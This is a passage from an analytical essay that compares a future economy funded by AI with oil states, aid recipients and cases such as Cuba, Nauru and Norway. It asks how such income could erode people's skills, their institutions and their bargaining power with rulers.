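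The period after mass armies shrank may matter more for AI. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States stopped in 1973. Neither took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers, though both cut top tax rates sharply in the 1980s. This suggests that a right can outlast the need that helped create it, and that a favourable share of income may be less durable. But both governments still needed these people as workers and taxpayers, and governments might not need them in those roles under AI provision.

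### If machines police and fight

The threat of revolt works only if the ruler's forces might lose or refuse to fight. Eibl and Hertog list defections among the security forces as a risk of repression. In Iran, the army's declaration of neutrality ended the monarchy. Automated forces would not refuse for the reasons soldiers do, a danger Kulveit and colleagues also stress.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt explains Oman's generosity, but they argue against relying on that fear because AI surveillance could find nearly every serious threat early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They also expect that a ruler who has bought off a rebellion could return to repression later.

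That last point is doubtful as a claim about the past. Oman's child mortality kept falling for decades after the rebels' defeat, and Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. But a ruler with reliable automated police would have less reason to fear such opposition, so Oman's experience can't settle what would happen under AI provision.

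Automation could also make repression affordable for more rulers. In the earlier example, a ruler with an income of 400 would not pay 100 for guards who cut the risk of losing power from 20% to 5%. If machines could do the same for 10, the ruler's expected income would rise from 320 to about 370. Cheap automated guards would therefore tempt even rulers who had never had much rent, including those who still relied on ordinary taxes.

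No government can yet police a country or fight a war without people. Someone has to command the machines, repair them and choose their targets. Those people could refuse an order or seize power themselves. A ruler might have to keep a few hundred of them loyal instead of a hundred thousand soldiers. That would be easier in most respects, but each of them could do more damage than a soldier could.

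### Votes, property and law

People in a democracy don't need to threaten revolt, because they can vote a government out. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the harm they predict. Established democracies have mostly withstood oil income, though few have depended on it heavily. Elections would probably restrain an AI-funded government as long as officials, judges and soldiers expected one another to respect the result. If machines did the work of those people, that restraint would depend on who controlled the machines.

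Property could give people an income that the government did not have to grant each year. A citizen with shares in an AI company has a legal claim to part of its profits, and the company's large investors would also want courts that protect shareholders. Yet contracts and rich home governments did not stop oil states from taking over oil companies' assets in the 1970s, and small shareholders would have much less power to resist.

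The law also supported Venezuela's oil workers. The constitution gave international human rights treaties precedence over ordinary law, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found that the strike was legitimate. Many of the dismissed workers appealed. By 2005 the government counted 6,195 cases as resolved, but in 6,048 of them the workers had dropped their claims. Venezuela's courts were not independent. Law protects people better where courts are independent, but even independent judges need someone to carry out their orders.

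### The few people who could switch it off

Some people would keep a lot of power over AI provision because they run the supply. They would differ mainly in how quickly their actions took effect. Grid controllers could cut off a data centre within seconds. A strike at a chip factory would leave existing chips running, so the government might have years to find replacements. Researchers who walked out of an AI laboratory would delay better systems but not stop the current ones, and their absence would matter less as AI took over more of the research.

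AI could weaken all three groups by replacing them. Chávez needed months to bring in retired engineers and foreign contractors, but a government with AI systems able to run a refinery or a power grid could replace strikers on the first day. Strikers would have the most leverage if they did work that machines still did badly, such as unusual repairs, or if they physically controlled a switch.

A small group is also cheap to buy off. Paying 2,000 technicians $1 million a year each would cost $2 billion, while paying five million adults $2,000 each would cost $10 billion. The technicians might use their control over the supply for everyone's benefit, but they might also use it to get rich or to choose the next president. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that whoever controls superintelligent AI could take over, and recommends spreading data centres and chip production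 across democratic countries. This would make it harder for any one group to control or stop the whole supply, including a group with good intentions.

Even technicians who sided with the public would find it hard to cut off the government without also cutting off the public. Khomeini's committee faced a smaller version of this problem in the winter of 1978, but Iran's strikers could stop oil exports and still send some fuel to Iranian homes. If the same data centres ran the president's police and the country's farms, switching them off would stop both. The president could then wait for people to get hungry, unless they could feed themselves without AI.

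## Recovery when the supply stops

Many governments have lost income they relied on because oil fields ran down, allies collapsed or donors changed their minds. When oil production declined slowly, people usually gained some power over their rulers. Sudden losses have mostly turned out worse. Some countries have replaced the lost income without becoming better at supporting themselves.

### Democracy after the oil peak

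*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked after 1960 and then fell for at least ten years. It measured democracy by the V-Dem Polyarchy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. A point here means 0.01 on that index.

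Andersen and colleagues used an event study, which lines countries up by the year their oil production peaked instead of by calendar year. Suppose one country's production peaks in 1985 and another's in 2001. Between 1984 and 1995, the first country's democracy score rises by 12 points and the second's by 5. The second country's production is still growing, so its 5 points represent the general trend among oil producers, and only the first country's other 7 points count as an effect of decline. Andersen and colleagues made this comparison for each year from ten years before the peak to twenty years after.

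Before the peak, the countries' scores followed the general trend. Ten years after the peak, their scores were about 7 points above the trend, and 33 of the 36 countries had gained relative to the trend. After fifteen years the gap was about 9 points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 15.

| Countries | Number | Gain after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 points |
| Peak before 1980 | 14 | 8 points (could be chance) |
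| Peak after 1980 | 22 | 13 points |
| Peak after 1980, larger producers | 6 | 20 points |
| Peak after 1980, smaller producers | 16 | 14 points |

The last two rows don't average to 13 because the researchers estimated each group separately. With only six larger producers, the gap between 20 and 14 points could easily be due to chance. The weaker result before 1980 fits the earlier finding that oil began to protect autocrats only after governments took the rent from foreign companies. Another reason may be that oil production per person in Iran, Qatar, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia peaked in 1973 or 1974, just as the price of oil roughly quadrupled, so these countries earned far more even as they produced less per person.

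In the 27 countries with revenue data, government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was lower by about 10% of GDP ten years after it. This revenue includes ordinary taxes, so these governments had not replaced the lost oil money by taxing their people. A new tax bargain therefore probably explains little of the early gain in democracy. Protests for democracy became more common over the first six or seven years, and elections became more competitive. Killings and torture by government agents did not increase, and after ten years they fell sharply. Rulers with less money may have been unable to pay for a crackdown or unwilling to risk one.

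A coup or war near the peak could have changed both a country's politics and its oil production. Andersen and colleagues found 13 countries where such an event might have mattered, and the result held when they left out all 13.

Angola, Oman and the Republic of Congo had some of the largest gains in democracy scores, but all three are still autocracies. The 13-point gain for countries that peaked after 1980 is so large partly because it compares them with other oil producers. They had been falling behind countries without oil until their peak, and afterwards they mostly just stopped falling behind.

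These countries also had advantages that a country losing AI provision might lack. Production fell over many years, which gave people and governments time to adjust. People's work had kept its value, so they could still earn a living and go on strike.

### When oil money stops suddenly

Oil prices can fall much faster than oil fields run dry. Vlaskamp's *Pathways to instability* examined 29 oil states during the 1980s, when a glut cut the price from about $37 a barrel to less than $20. In 11 of them, falling oil income contributed to serious instability, such as violent protests, attempted coups or civil war. All 11 depended heavily on oil but earned less than about $2,000 per person from it. None of the states with more oil money per person, such as Kuwait and Norway, became unstable because of the glut. The count of 11 depends partly on Vlaskamp's case-by-case judgment of whether oil was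 to blame.

Instability gave people an opportunity, but rulers often recovered. In Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Mexico and Nigeria, governments bought support with oil money until they could no longer afford to. Protests followed, and in the three African countries they led to elections in the early 1990s. Cameroon's president won narrowly and rebuilt an authoritarian state. Congo's president lost, but returned to power after a series of civil wars. Nigeria's military rulers annulled the result. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency only in 2000, 18 years after the country defaulted on its debts.

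Losing revenue can also make a government more predatory. Oil paid for more than 95% of South Sudan's budget when its leaders shut down production in 2012 in a dispute with Sudan over sharing the revenue. They expected the shutdown to be brief. The government had kept the peace by paying rival armed groups (Sarkar, Spatz and colleagues, 2024, *Traumatic Decarbonization in Fragile States*). Losing that money helped start a civil war, and the groups then lived by taxing and raiding the people under their control. Those in power needed the population's wealth again, but they took it by force, much as Russia's rulers had taxed the peasants.

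Sarkar and colleagues also studied Ecuador, Iraq, Nigeria, Sudan and Venezuela. None of the six countries became a democracy or built a productive economy after losing oil revenue, and rulers easily reversed whatever protesters won. But all six were fragile states, so they can't show how a country with strong courts and parties would cope.

Ahmed, Schwab and Werker argue in *The political transfer problem* that existing institutions largely decide what happens when outside money stops. They studied countries without oil that had received aid, loans or trade subsidies when oil was expensive. After the money dried up in the 1980s, many countries in Latin America and Eastern Europe became democracies, while Muslim-majority countries had more civil wars. They attribute this difference to whether a country's institutions made whoever won power share public money with other groups. They tried to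 account for the end of the Cold War and the many other differences between the regions, but a comparison of a few regions can't establish that institutions were the cause.

A ruler short of money may also make concessions without giving up power. Baehr (2026), in *Energy Transitions and Political Transformation*, studied oil exporters that lost revenue when American shale production grew rapidly. They did not become broadly more democratic, but they protected public services and reduced how much money insiders took, apparently because they feared unrest. This seems to conflict with the gains after oil peaks, but rulers may respond differently to a fall in price because they can hope that prices, unlike exhausted oil fields, will recover.

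### Cuba after Soviet subsidies

When the Soviet bloc collapsed, Cuba lost its main supporter and a subsidy worth about a quarter of its national income, according to the Lexington Institute's *Survival Story*. Oil deliveries fell from 13.3 million tons in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. Between 1989 and 1993, imports fell by 75% and GDP by 35%. The economy shrank by more than the value of the subsidy because factories, buses and farms could not run without the imports the subsidy had paid for.

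Cuba's government wanted the country to feed itself. But Portuondo Botta (2026) explains in *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)* that the country's farms relied on imported supplies, and production collapsed when these stopped. A country could make the same mistake by counting its own farms as protection against an AI outage when those farms need AI to run.

Cuba also imported about half its food. The food energy available per person fell by 40%, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* reports that surveys in two cities found people ate 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 and 1,863 in 1993. Anaemia became more common, and an epidemic of nerve damage harmed many people's sight.

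Morris reports in *Unexpected Cuba* that Cuba's income per head took about a decade to return to its 1990 level, which was typical of former members of the Soviet trading bloc. This is encouraging about skills, since Cuba kept its doctors, engineers and farmers and needed their work as much as ever, but less encouraging about misrule, because the Communist Party stayed in power throughout.

The recovery did not make Cuba self-sufficient either. In 2000 Venezuela began to supply it with cheap oil, and in 2026 tighter American sanctions cut off most of its fuel. The economist Pedro Monreal estimates that GDP will fall by 26 to 31% in 2026, according to 14ymedio's *Desde enero, la economía cubana cae al doble del ritmo registrado* (2026). The United Nations' economic commission for Latin America forecast a fall of 10.3%.

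Monreal's estimate is probably somewhat too high. The value of state output fell by 13.4% in the first half of the year, and dividing by the 15 to 20% rise in prices that he assumed gives a real fall of about 25 to 28%. The figures also leave out private businesses, which may have done better. Even a 25% fall would be far worse than the 14.9% fall in 1993, the worst year of the earlier crisis. Monreal blames the sanctions for most of the sudden drop, but he also blames a fragile power grid and years of failed reforms. Cuba may therefore have been less able to withstand its second loss than its first.

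### Nauru after phosphate

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,600 people, became rich by mining phosphate for fertiliser. In 1975 its income per person was second only to Saudi Arabia's, by one estimate. *Nauru* (Howes and Surandiran, 2021) describes how the government spent most of the money on consumption and high public wages, and invested much of the rest badly. By value, annual phosphate exports in the 1990s were little more than a fifth of their 1970s level. The trust fund meant to replace the phosphate income shrank from A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$0.3 billion in 2004, when the government could barely pay its bills.

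Nauruans couldn't easily go back to living off the land. The island has lost at least 80% of its original vegetation since the early 1900s, according to Dauvergne's *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*. A society can therefore lose the means to support itself even if its people remember how their grandparents did it.

Nauru then became rich again by finding new rents. Australia pays to keep a detention centre for asylum seekers there, and foreign fleets buy licences to fish for tuna in its waters. Government revenue rose from A$30 million in 2011/12 to A$269 million in 2019/20, after adjusting for inflation. The detention centre accounted for 58% of that revenue, although by early 2020 only 211 asylum seekers remained. The government employed 51% of the island's workers and the centre another 15%.

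Nauru's national income per person grew by an average of 4.9% a year between 2009 and 2024, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Nauru's remarkable recent economic success* (2026). The number of public administration jobs almost doubled between 2011 and 2021, but the number of health and education workers barely rose. Nauru still has the lowest life expectancy of any Pacific island country. That may have more to do with its size than with its rents, since any country so small would struggle to run a good hospital.

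Nauru learned something about saving. In 2016 it set up a second fund, which Australia and Taiwan helped to manage and which is now worth as much as the island's annual economic output. The fund gives the country time to adjust if the new income stops, though people would still need to find another source of income. A country that lost AI provision could restore public spending just as quickly by finding a new source of rent, without regaining the ability to manage alone.

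### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and several European governments also cut theirs. Many African HIV programmes depended on this money. *Breaking barriers, changing paradigms* (Chola, Robalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American cuts disrupted prevention and treatment, left programmes short of staff and made patients' records harder to access. Prevention work with teenagers and the groups most at risk was among the hardest hit.

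Some governments responded quickly. In February Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the health budget. South Africa already bought its own HIV drugs, so most patients could continue treatment, but American money had paid for thousands of health workers. In July South Africa's health minister announced an extra 753 million rand, about a tenth of what the United States had been giving the country's HIV programme each year. So after six months, even a fairly capable government had replaced only a small part of the money.

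The health workers still knew how to test for HIV, so a government that found the money could rehire them within weeks. Rehiring would get harder with time, because unpaid nurses move abroad or find other work. But if a donor's project kept the patient records, nurses might have drugs and still not know who is due for treatment after the project ends. A country that relied on an AI company to run its clinics could lose its records in the same way.

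### How long a profession can wait

If nobody has trained for a profession in decades, money alone can't restore it. Suppose there were 100,000 of the grid engineers described earlier when recruitment stopped, and 2,500 retire each year for 40 years. After 20 years, the AI systems fail and 50,000 engineers remain. Training a new one takes four years, during which another 10,000 will retire, leaving 40,000 to teach. If each teaches one person, the country will have 80,000 engineers after four years.

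| Years without recruits | Engineers left | Can stay for four years | Engineers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 30 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 35 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 38 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

After 35 years, the country could still rebuild the profession, but slowly. The last of the old engineers would retire soon after the first course, leaving the 2,500 people they had trained to teach the next group. If numbers then doubled every four years, the country would reach 80,000 engineers 24 years after training began. Had training begun 15 years earlier, recovery would have taken four years.

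After 38 years there are still 5,000 engineers, but all of them will retire within two years, so none can teach a four-year course to the end. The last chance to start such a course would have come two years earlier, when 10,000 engineers were still working. Official figures might therefore show thousands of qualified people after it was too late to train successors in the usual way.

The limit is less strict in practice. Retired engineers could come back to teach, as one came back to work at Venezuela's Paraguaná refinery, and a good teacher can take more than one student. With ten students each, the 2,500 teachers available after 35 years could train 25,000 people in four years, but those teachers would also have to keep the power on. The example also assumes they are still good at their jobs, but after decades of watching AI do the work, many would need retraining themselves.

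### Outages of AI services

AI services have already failed for hours at a time. On 10 June 2025, many people could not use ChatGPT for much of the day after a routine software update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from the network. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, blocked both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A user who kept accounts with both as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

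These outages were too short to test whether people could recover from losing AI. Most users could wait, or do the work themselves with skills they learned before they had a chatbot.

People still had to make the repairs. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, then found that an oversized file was crashing their software. In October 2025, an automated system at Amazon's cloud-computing business deleted the internet address of an important database and could not restore it, so engineers had to do so by hand. Both companies had staff who understood the system and had access to it. A country that bought its AI from abroad might have neither the expertise nor the access, and would then have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

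### Whether people's work regains its value

If AI systems stopped altogether, people's work would become valuable again. In the earlier model of a selfish ruler, its value would rise from 50 back towards 100, and the ruler would again profit from building schools. People would also regain some bargaining power, since the ruler would need them to run farms and perhaps serve as police. But those who had never learned a trade would have little to offer at first, and the ruler might use force, as South Sudan's armed groups did, before people could organise.

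A government could also lose its AI revenue while the machines kept working, if competition wiped out the AI companies' profits or the companies moved those profits abroad. In the model, the people would then keep only 300, compared with 1,200 if the machines stopped and human work regained its full value.

Outside help could make up for some of what a country had lost. Foreign engineers could restart a power grid, and food aid could feed people while they learned to farm. But other countries can only help if they have something to spare. Australia could pay Nauru because the Australian economy did not depend on Nauru's phosphate. If one AI company supplied fifty countries and failed in all of them, they would all need the same engineers at the same time.

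## How far AI income resembles oil or aid

The evidence from oil states and aid recipients applies to AI provision only where AI income would work like income from oil or aid. AI income would be more dangerous than oil income in some respects and safer in others. Most countries would buy AI rather than sell it, so they would have no such income.

The best-supported claim about oil states is that oil has helped autocrats keep power since about 1980. Critics of the AI argument object that the resource curse is unproven, and the evidence from before 1980 and from outside the Gulf is weak or disputed. The oil evidence is therefore a reason to worry about an autocrat funded by AI, but not to predict that people living on AI income will be poor.

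*Position* exaggerates when it describes most Saudis, Omanis and Venezuelans as living in abject poverty. The World Bank classifies Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries. The claim is closest to true of Venezuela, where a university survey classed about three-quarters of the population as extremely poor in 2021. But by then Venezuela's oil income had collapsed after years of misgovernment, so its poverty illustrates the danger of losing a supply at least as much as the danger of living on one.

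### Who collects the money

Andersen and Ross found that oil measurably protected autocrats only after governments had taken the rent from foreign companies. AI income still goes to companies, and some of the best-known ones are losing money. The table shows results for the third quarter of 2026. The Nvidia figures cover the quarter that ended on 25 October and come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The other figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

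| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss |

The companies measure revenue and profit differently, but that can't explain a contrast this large. OpenAI spent at least $2.09 for every dollar it received.

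An AI company can earn rent and still make a loss. Suppose an AI system brings in $10 billion and costs $6 billion to run, while its owner spends $15 billion on developing the next one. The existing system earns $4 billion of rent, but the company loses $11 billion. A tax on profits would collect nothing. Investors clearly expect large profits later. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

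For now this makes the danger smaller than with oil, since no ruler depends on AI rent. But governments have begun to take a share. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, and Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from some chip sales to China. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how AI companies and the state could merge into a single complex. Governments afraid of falling behind China would help fund the companies, guard their secrets and limit their competitors. A president might then control AI income without formally taking it.

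### Whether rivals compete the rent away

The owner of an oil field can live off its wells for years. Some critics of the oil comparison argue that an AI company's owners can't become rentiers like this, because they have to keep reinvesting or rivals would soon overtake the company.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. The company has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup such spending. OpenAI has been cutting its prices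 aggressively.

But the money that one company loses to competition may become another company's rent. AI developers spend much of their money on computing, and Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. If AI systems became as interchangeable as petrol, the rent might go to the owners of chips, electricity or land, or to companies that build products on top of the systems. Carvalho points out that investors in the 1990s expected suppliers of internet equipment, such as Cisco, to make huge profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon made them instead.

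Competition would remove the rent altogether only if every stage of AI supply were competitive. Even then, it would not protect people from displacement. It could also make the owners of AI less generous, because a company that must spend every dollar keeping up with its rivals has no money left for people it doesn't need.

### An income that need not run out

Oil fields run dry, so a far-sighted ruler has a reason to educate people who could pay taxes later. Drago and Laine think AI income is worse than oil because AI systems don't use up a deposit, so a government could rely on the income indefinitely. Countries would also miss the gains in democracy that tended to follow a peak in oil production.

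A particular country could still lose its AI income quickly, since chips need replacing every few years and a foreign rival might build a better system. Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, paid about 23% of Finland's corporate tax between 1998 and 2007, by one estimate. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Nokia lost most of its market within a few years. Finland's economy stagnated for years, but the country remained a democracy and kept its tax office, and many of Nokia's engineers found other work.

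AI income could last longer than Nokia's and still end as suddenly. That combination would make recovery hardest, because a whole generation might never learn the skills it would need once the income stopped.

### Workers, officials and soldiers

The biggest difference between AI and oil is that AI replaces people's work. In the earlier model of a selfish ruler, rent alone did not reduce spending on schools, but replacing workers did. The danger is therefore larger with AI than with oil, and evidence from oil states can't show how much larger.

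AI could also replace officials and soldiers, whom every oil-rich ruler has needed. Carvalho cites research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases helped suppress it. China also exports this technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. Police officers still have to make arrests, so their refusal would matter, but a government can now watch more people with fewer officers.

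### Whether democracy came first

Most rich countries were democracies before AI arrived, which reduces the danger. Established democracies have mostly withstood oil income, and closing a school that people already use causes more anger than never building it.

Carvalho is less reassured by this. He thinks European elites shared power and wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest, and supported schools and healthcare because they needed productive workers. If AI removed both reasons, he expects elites would undo public education and refuse to pay for a universal basic income. In a working democracy, though, a majority who had lost their jobs could vote for a basic income. His prediction therefore requires AI to weaken democracy first, which he thinks it could do through surveillance and virtual worlds so absorbing that people lose interest in politics.

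AI might also lower the cost of food, medicine and housing, so that a ruler who cared only slightly about the public could give people a decent life for very little money. But governments sometimes refuse to provide even what they can afford. In December 2021 an expanded American child tax credit kept about 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of that month, even though the children's parents could vote.

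### State revenue so far

Drago and Laine set the warning level at 30% or more of a state's revenue coming from AI companies. Companies of every kind provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. American corporate tax fell from about 11% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year to about 9% in 2025, during the AI boom. One reason is a 2025 law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits, so building data centres lowers a company's tax bill at first.

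Even Nvidia's profits are small compared with the federal budget. Taxed at the full federal rate of 21%, they would bring in about $70 billion a year at their latest level, a little over 1% of federal revenue. The government would need more than twenty companies as profitable as Nvidia to get 30% of its revenue from them.

Ireland is much closer to Drago and Laine's warning level. In 2023 it got more than a quarter of its tax revenue from companies, and ten of them paid about half of that. Yet it is a stable democracy in which most adults work. The gauge doesn't show whether the companies that pay a lot of a country's tax still need to employ its people.

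Automation may also strain public finances long before it provides a rent to live on. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model this for the European Union (EU), where governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, such as profits. Suppose a government takes 40% of wages and 20% of capital income. If total income is 100 and wages are 60 of it, the government collects 32. Automation then raises total income to 112 but cuts the wage share to 55%, so the government collects 34.7. If public services cost 32 before and grow as fast as the economy, they now cost 35.8, which leaves the government short by about 1% of the economy even though its revenue has risen.

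The full model gives a similar result. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services, initially saving 20% on each task. Output grows by 12%, but the EU's combined deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, a measure of the size of the economy. Slovakia's and Greece's deficits grow over three times as much as those of Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mostly because the gap between taxes on wages and on capital varies by country.

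These results assume that governments provide more healthcare, education and other services as people want more of them. If governments kept services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 points. They could also save money by letting pensions and benefits grow more slowly than the economy. So automation does not have to cause a budget crisis, but avoiding one would mean raising taxes or denying voters some of what they want.

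Wages rise in the main scenario even though their share of income falls, and the model leaves out any rise in unemployment. It therefore describes a fairly mild stage of automation, well short of AI provision. An oil discovery makes a government less dependent on taxpayers, but automation at this stage would leave a government short of money and give it more reason to bargain with whoever can pay.

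### When AI companies pay the taxes

If paying tax brings a say in government, that say would go to AI companies. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that a government will consult the taxpayers who can most easily move what they own. An AI company can shift its profits abroad or build its next data centre there. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax to "strike a deal" with AI companies over new taxes, which would give the companies considerable power over what those governments pay for.

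Ireland shows how far a government may go to protect such a taxpayer. In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland and Apple both fought the order, and Ireland got to keep the money only because they lost in court in 2024. The Irish government was also defending its right to set its own taxes and its appeal to other multinationals.

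AI companies could also pressure a government by withholding their product. Carvalho compares this to a national strike. A company that cut off a country's hospitals and tax offices would have the kind of power Iran's oil workers had in 1978, but a few executives could use it without persuading 37,000 people to stop work. They would be safest doing this to a foreign country, because a government could arrest executives and seize data centres on its own territory.

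This makes AI income more dangerous than oil for ordinary people's bargaining power, at least where companies keep control of it. The English tax bargain also gave a voice mainly to the rich at first. Other people gained theirs later, partly because governments and employers needed them as soldiers and workers. Under AI provision, influence might never spread beyond the companies in this way.

### Countries that buy AI from abroad

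Most countries have no leading AI company and would have to import AI. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) study "sovereign AI", the data centres, cloud services and language models that companies sell to governments as a way for countries to control their own AI. They compare these deals with the concessions that once gave Western companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land in the Middle East. A major difference, they point out, is that the oil companies were buying a resource from the host country, whereas AI companies are selling one to it.

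That difference leaves the host country weaker. In the 1970s, oil states could take over the wells and keep selling the oil. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would have the chips, but it might still depend on foreigners to replace them and supply better AI systems.

A country that imports AI resembles an aid recipient in that a foreign supplier can set conditions or stop the supply. Unlike an aid recipient, it has to pay the supplier, so it must earn foreign currency, perhaps from exports that AI has made less valuable. The Philippines, for example, earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other office work for foreign clients. If those clients switched to AI, the country would lose this income just as it needed more money to pay for AI.

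The government of a country that imports AI services would also lose tax revenue. Suppose an accounting firm replaces a clerk who earns $10,000 a year with a foreign AI service that does the job better for the same price. The clerk paid $2,000 in income tax and about $1,000 in sales taxes. The AI company might pay that government nothing, because it can book its profit abroad.

Foreign ownership also worsens the fiscal outcomes that Bastani and colleagues find. If foreigners own the additional machines, the deficit rises even when the government keeps services at their present level. The owners' income leaves the country, so the government can't tax what they spend and may not be able to tax what they earn.

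*Position* proposes taxing AI where customers use it, regardless of where the company is based. At the paper's example rate of 10%, the tax on the accounting firm's service would raise $1,000, a third of what the government lost. It may raise even less, because the proposal exempts AI that one business sells to another, which would include much of the AI that replaces employees.

Importing AI carries less risk of misrule than owning it, because the ruler gets no rent to spend on guards and patronage and still needs whatever taxes people can pay. But it puts recovery at greater risk, because a foreign government could have the supply cut off in a dispute. Carvalho warns that developing countries might have little to bargain with except resources such as rare minerals. He thinks this threat would mostly disappear if AI became cheap enough for every country to run its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese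 company, made that more likely in January 2025 by releasing a powerful model that anyone could download.

### Colonised peoples and the samurai

According to Carvalho, the closest precedent for the worst effects of AI is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities could no longer live as they had but struggled to find a place in the new economy, and young people lost the adults they would have learned from.

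Carvalho thinks AI could cause a similar collapse in skills by discouraging people from learning. In his example, an AI system improves from outperforming half of all programmers to outperforming 85% of them. Students hear about this and decide not to learn programming. The next generation is less skilled, so the same system might outperform 95% of them without having improved.

The comparison with colonised peoples covers the loss of skills and of a way of life, on which oil states offer little evidence. But besides making people's work unnecessary, colonisers killed people, brought new diseases and took their land, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from no longer being needed. AI provision, by contrast, would supply people with goods.

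Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998), in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, found far fewer youth suicides in indigenous communities in British Columbia that ran more of their own services, such as schools, healthcare and policing. This suggests that control over institutions helped, but communities that were already doing well may have found it easier to take charge of these services, so the study can't show that control prevented suicides.

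Carvalho also mentions Japan's samurai, a less extreme case that may be more useful. In the early 1870s these hereditary warriors still lived on state stipends, although conscripts with rifles could now do their job. The stipends cost the government roughly a third of its revenue. In 1876 it replaced them with bonds that gave most samurai a much smaller income. Thousands rebelled the following year, and the new conscript army defeated them.

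The samurai lost their income soon after the state stopped needing them as warriors, and the soldiers who had replaced them put down their revolt. People who lived on state payments under AI provision could be in a similar position if machines did the policing. But many samurai could still become officials, teachers or police officers, whereas AI might have taken those jobs too. The Japanese government also had a strong reason to cut the stipends, because peasants paid for them through a heavy land tax and the state needed the money for other things. A government with plenty of AI income would have much less to gain by cutting people's payments.

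## Arrangements that keep capacity while income flows

Oil states have tried several ways of living on rent without becoming helpless, and politicians and researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI. Most of these arrangements protect people's income better than they protect any of the three capacities. The table shows which capacities each one protects, or probably would.

| Arrangement | Skills | Institutions | Bargaining power |
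|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund with ordinary taxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because people work and pay tax |
| Alaska's dividend without an income tax | Little effect | Loses the tax office | Only through votes |
| Saudi job quotas and new taxes | Yes | Partly | No sign yet |
| Tax on AI use | No | Partly | No |
| Public stakes in AI companies | No | Partly | Depends on who controls the shares |
| Personal ownership of AI | For a time | No | Yes, if people control the machines |
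| Practice and reserve staff | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Broad direct tax | No | Yes | Little |

### Norway's fund and Norway's taxes

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, as Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Its managers invest in thousands of companies around the world, so Norway's savings don't depend on the price of oil. Under a rule from 2001, the government should spend only as much of the fund as it expects the fund to earn in an average year, which it now puts at 3%, or almost $12,000 per citizen.

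Norway's oil fund pays into the ordinary government budget, not directly to citizens, and Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25% VAT. The fund limits how much oil money politicians can spend, but the taxes do more to preserve capacity because they keep the tax office running and the government dependent on people's work.

The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted by Drago and Laine, points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its experience therefore can't show that a fund would restrain a dictator. It is a better guide for rich democracies, which mostly have these things already. The spending rule is only a political agreement, and parliament could drop it by an ordinary majority. Norwegians have had little reason to demand that, since most of them earn a wage. If AI took their jobs,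 they might find the 3% limit much too low.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's voters created their oil fund in 1976. The state constitution puts at least a quarter of mineral royalties into it and forbids spending the principal. In 1980 the state abolished its income tax, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The legal formula for the dividend sets aside about half of the fund's average annual income.

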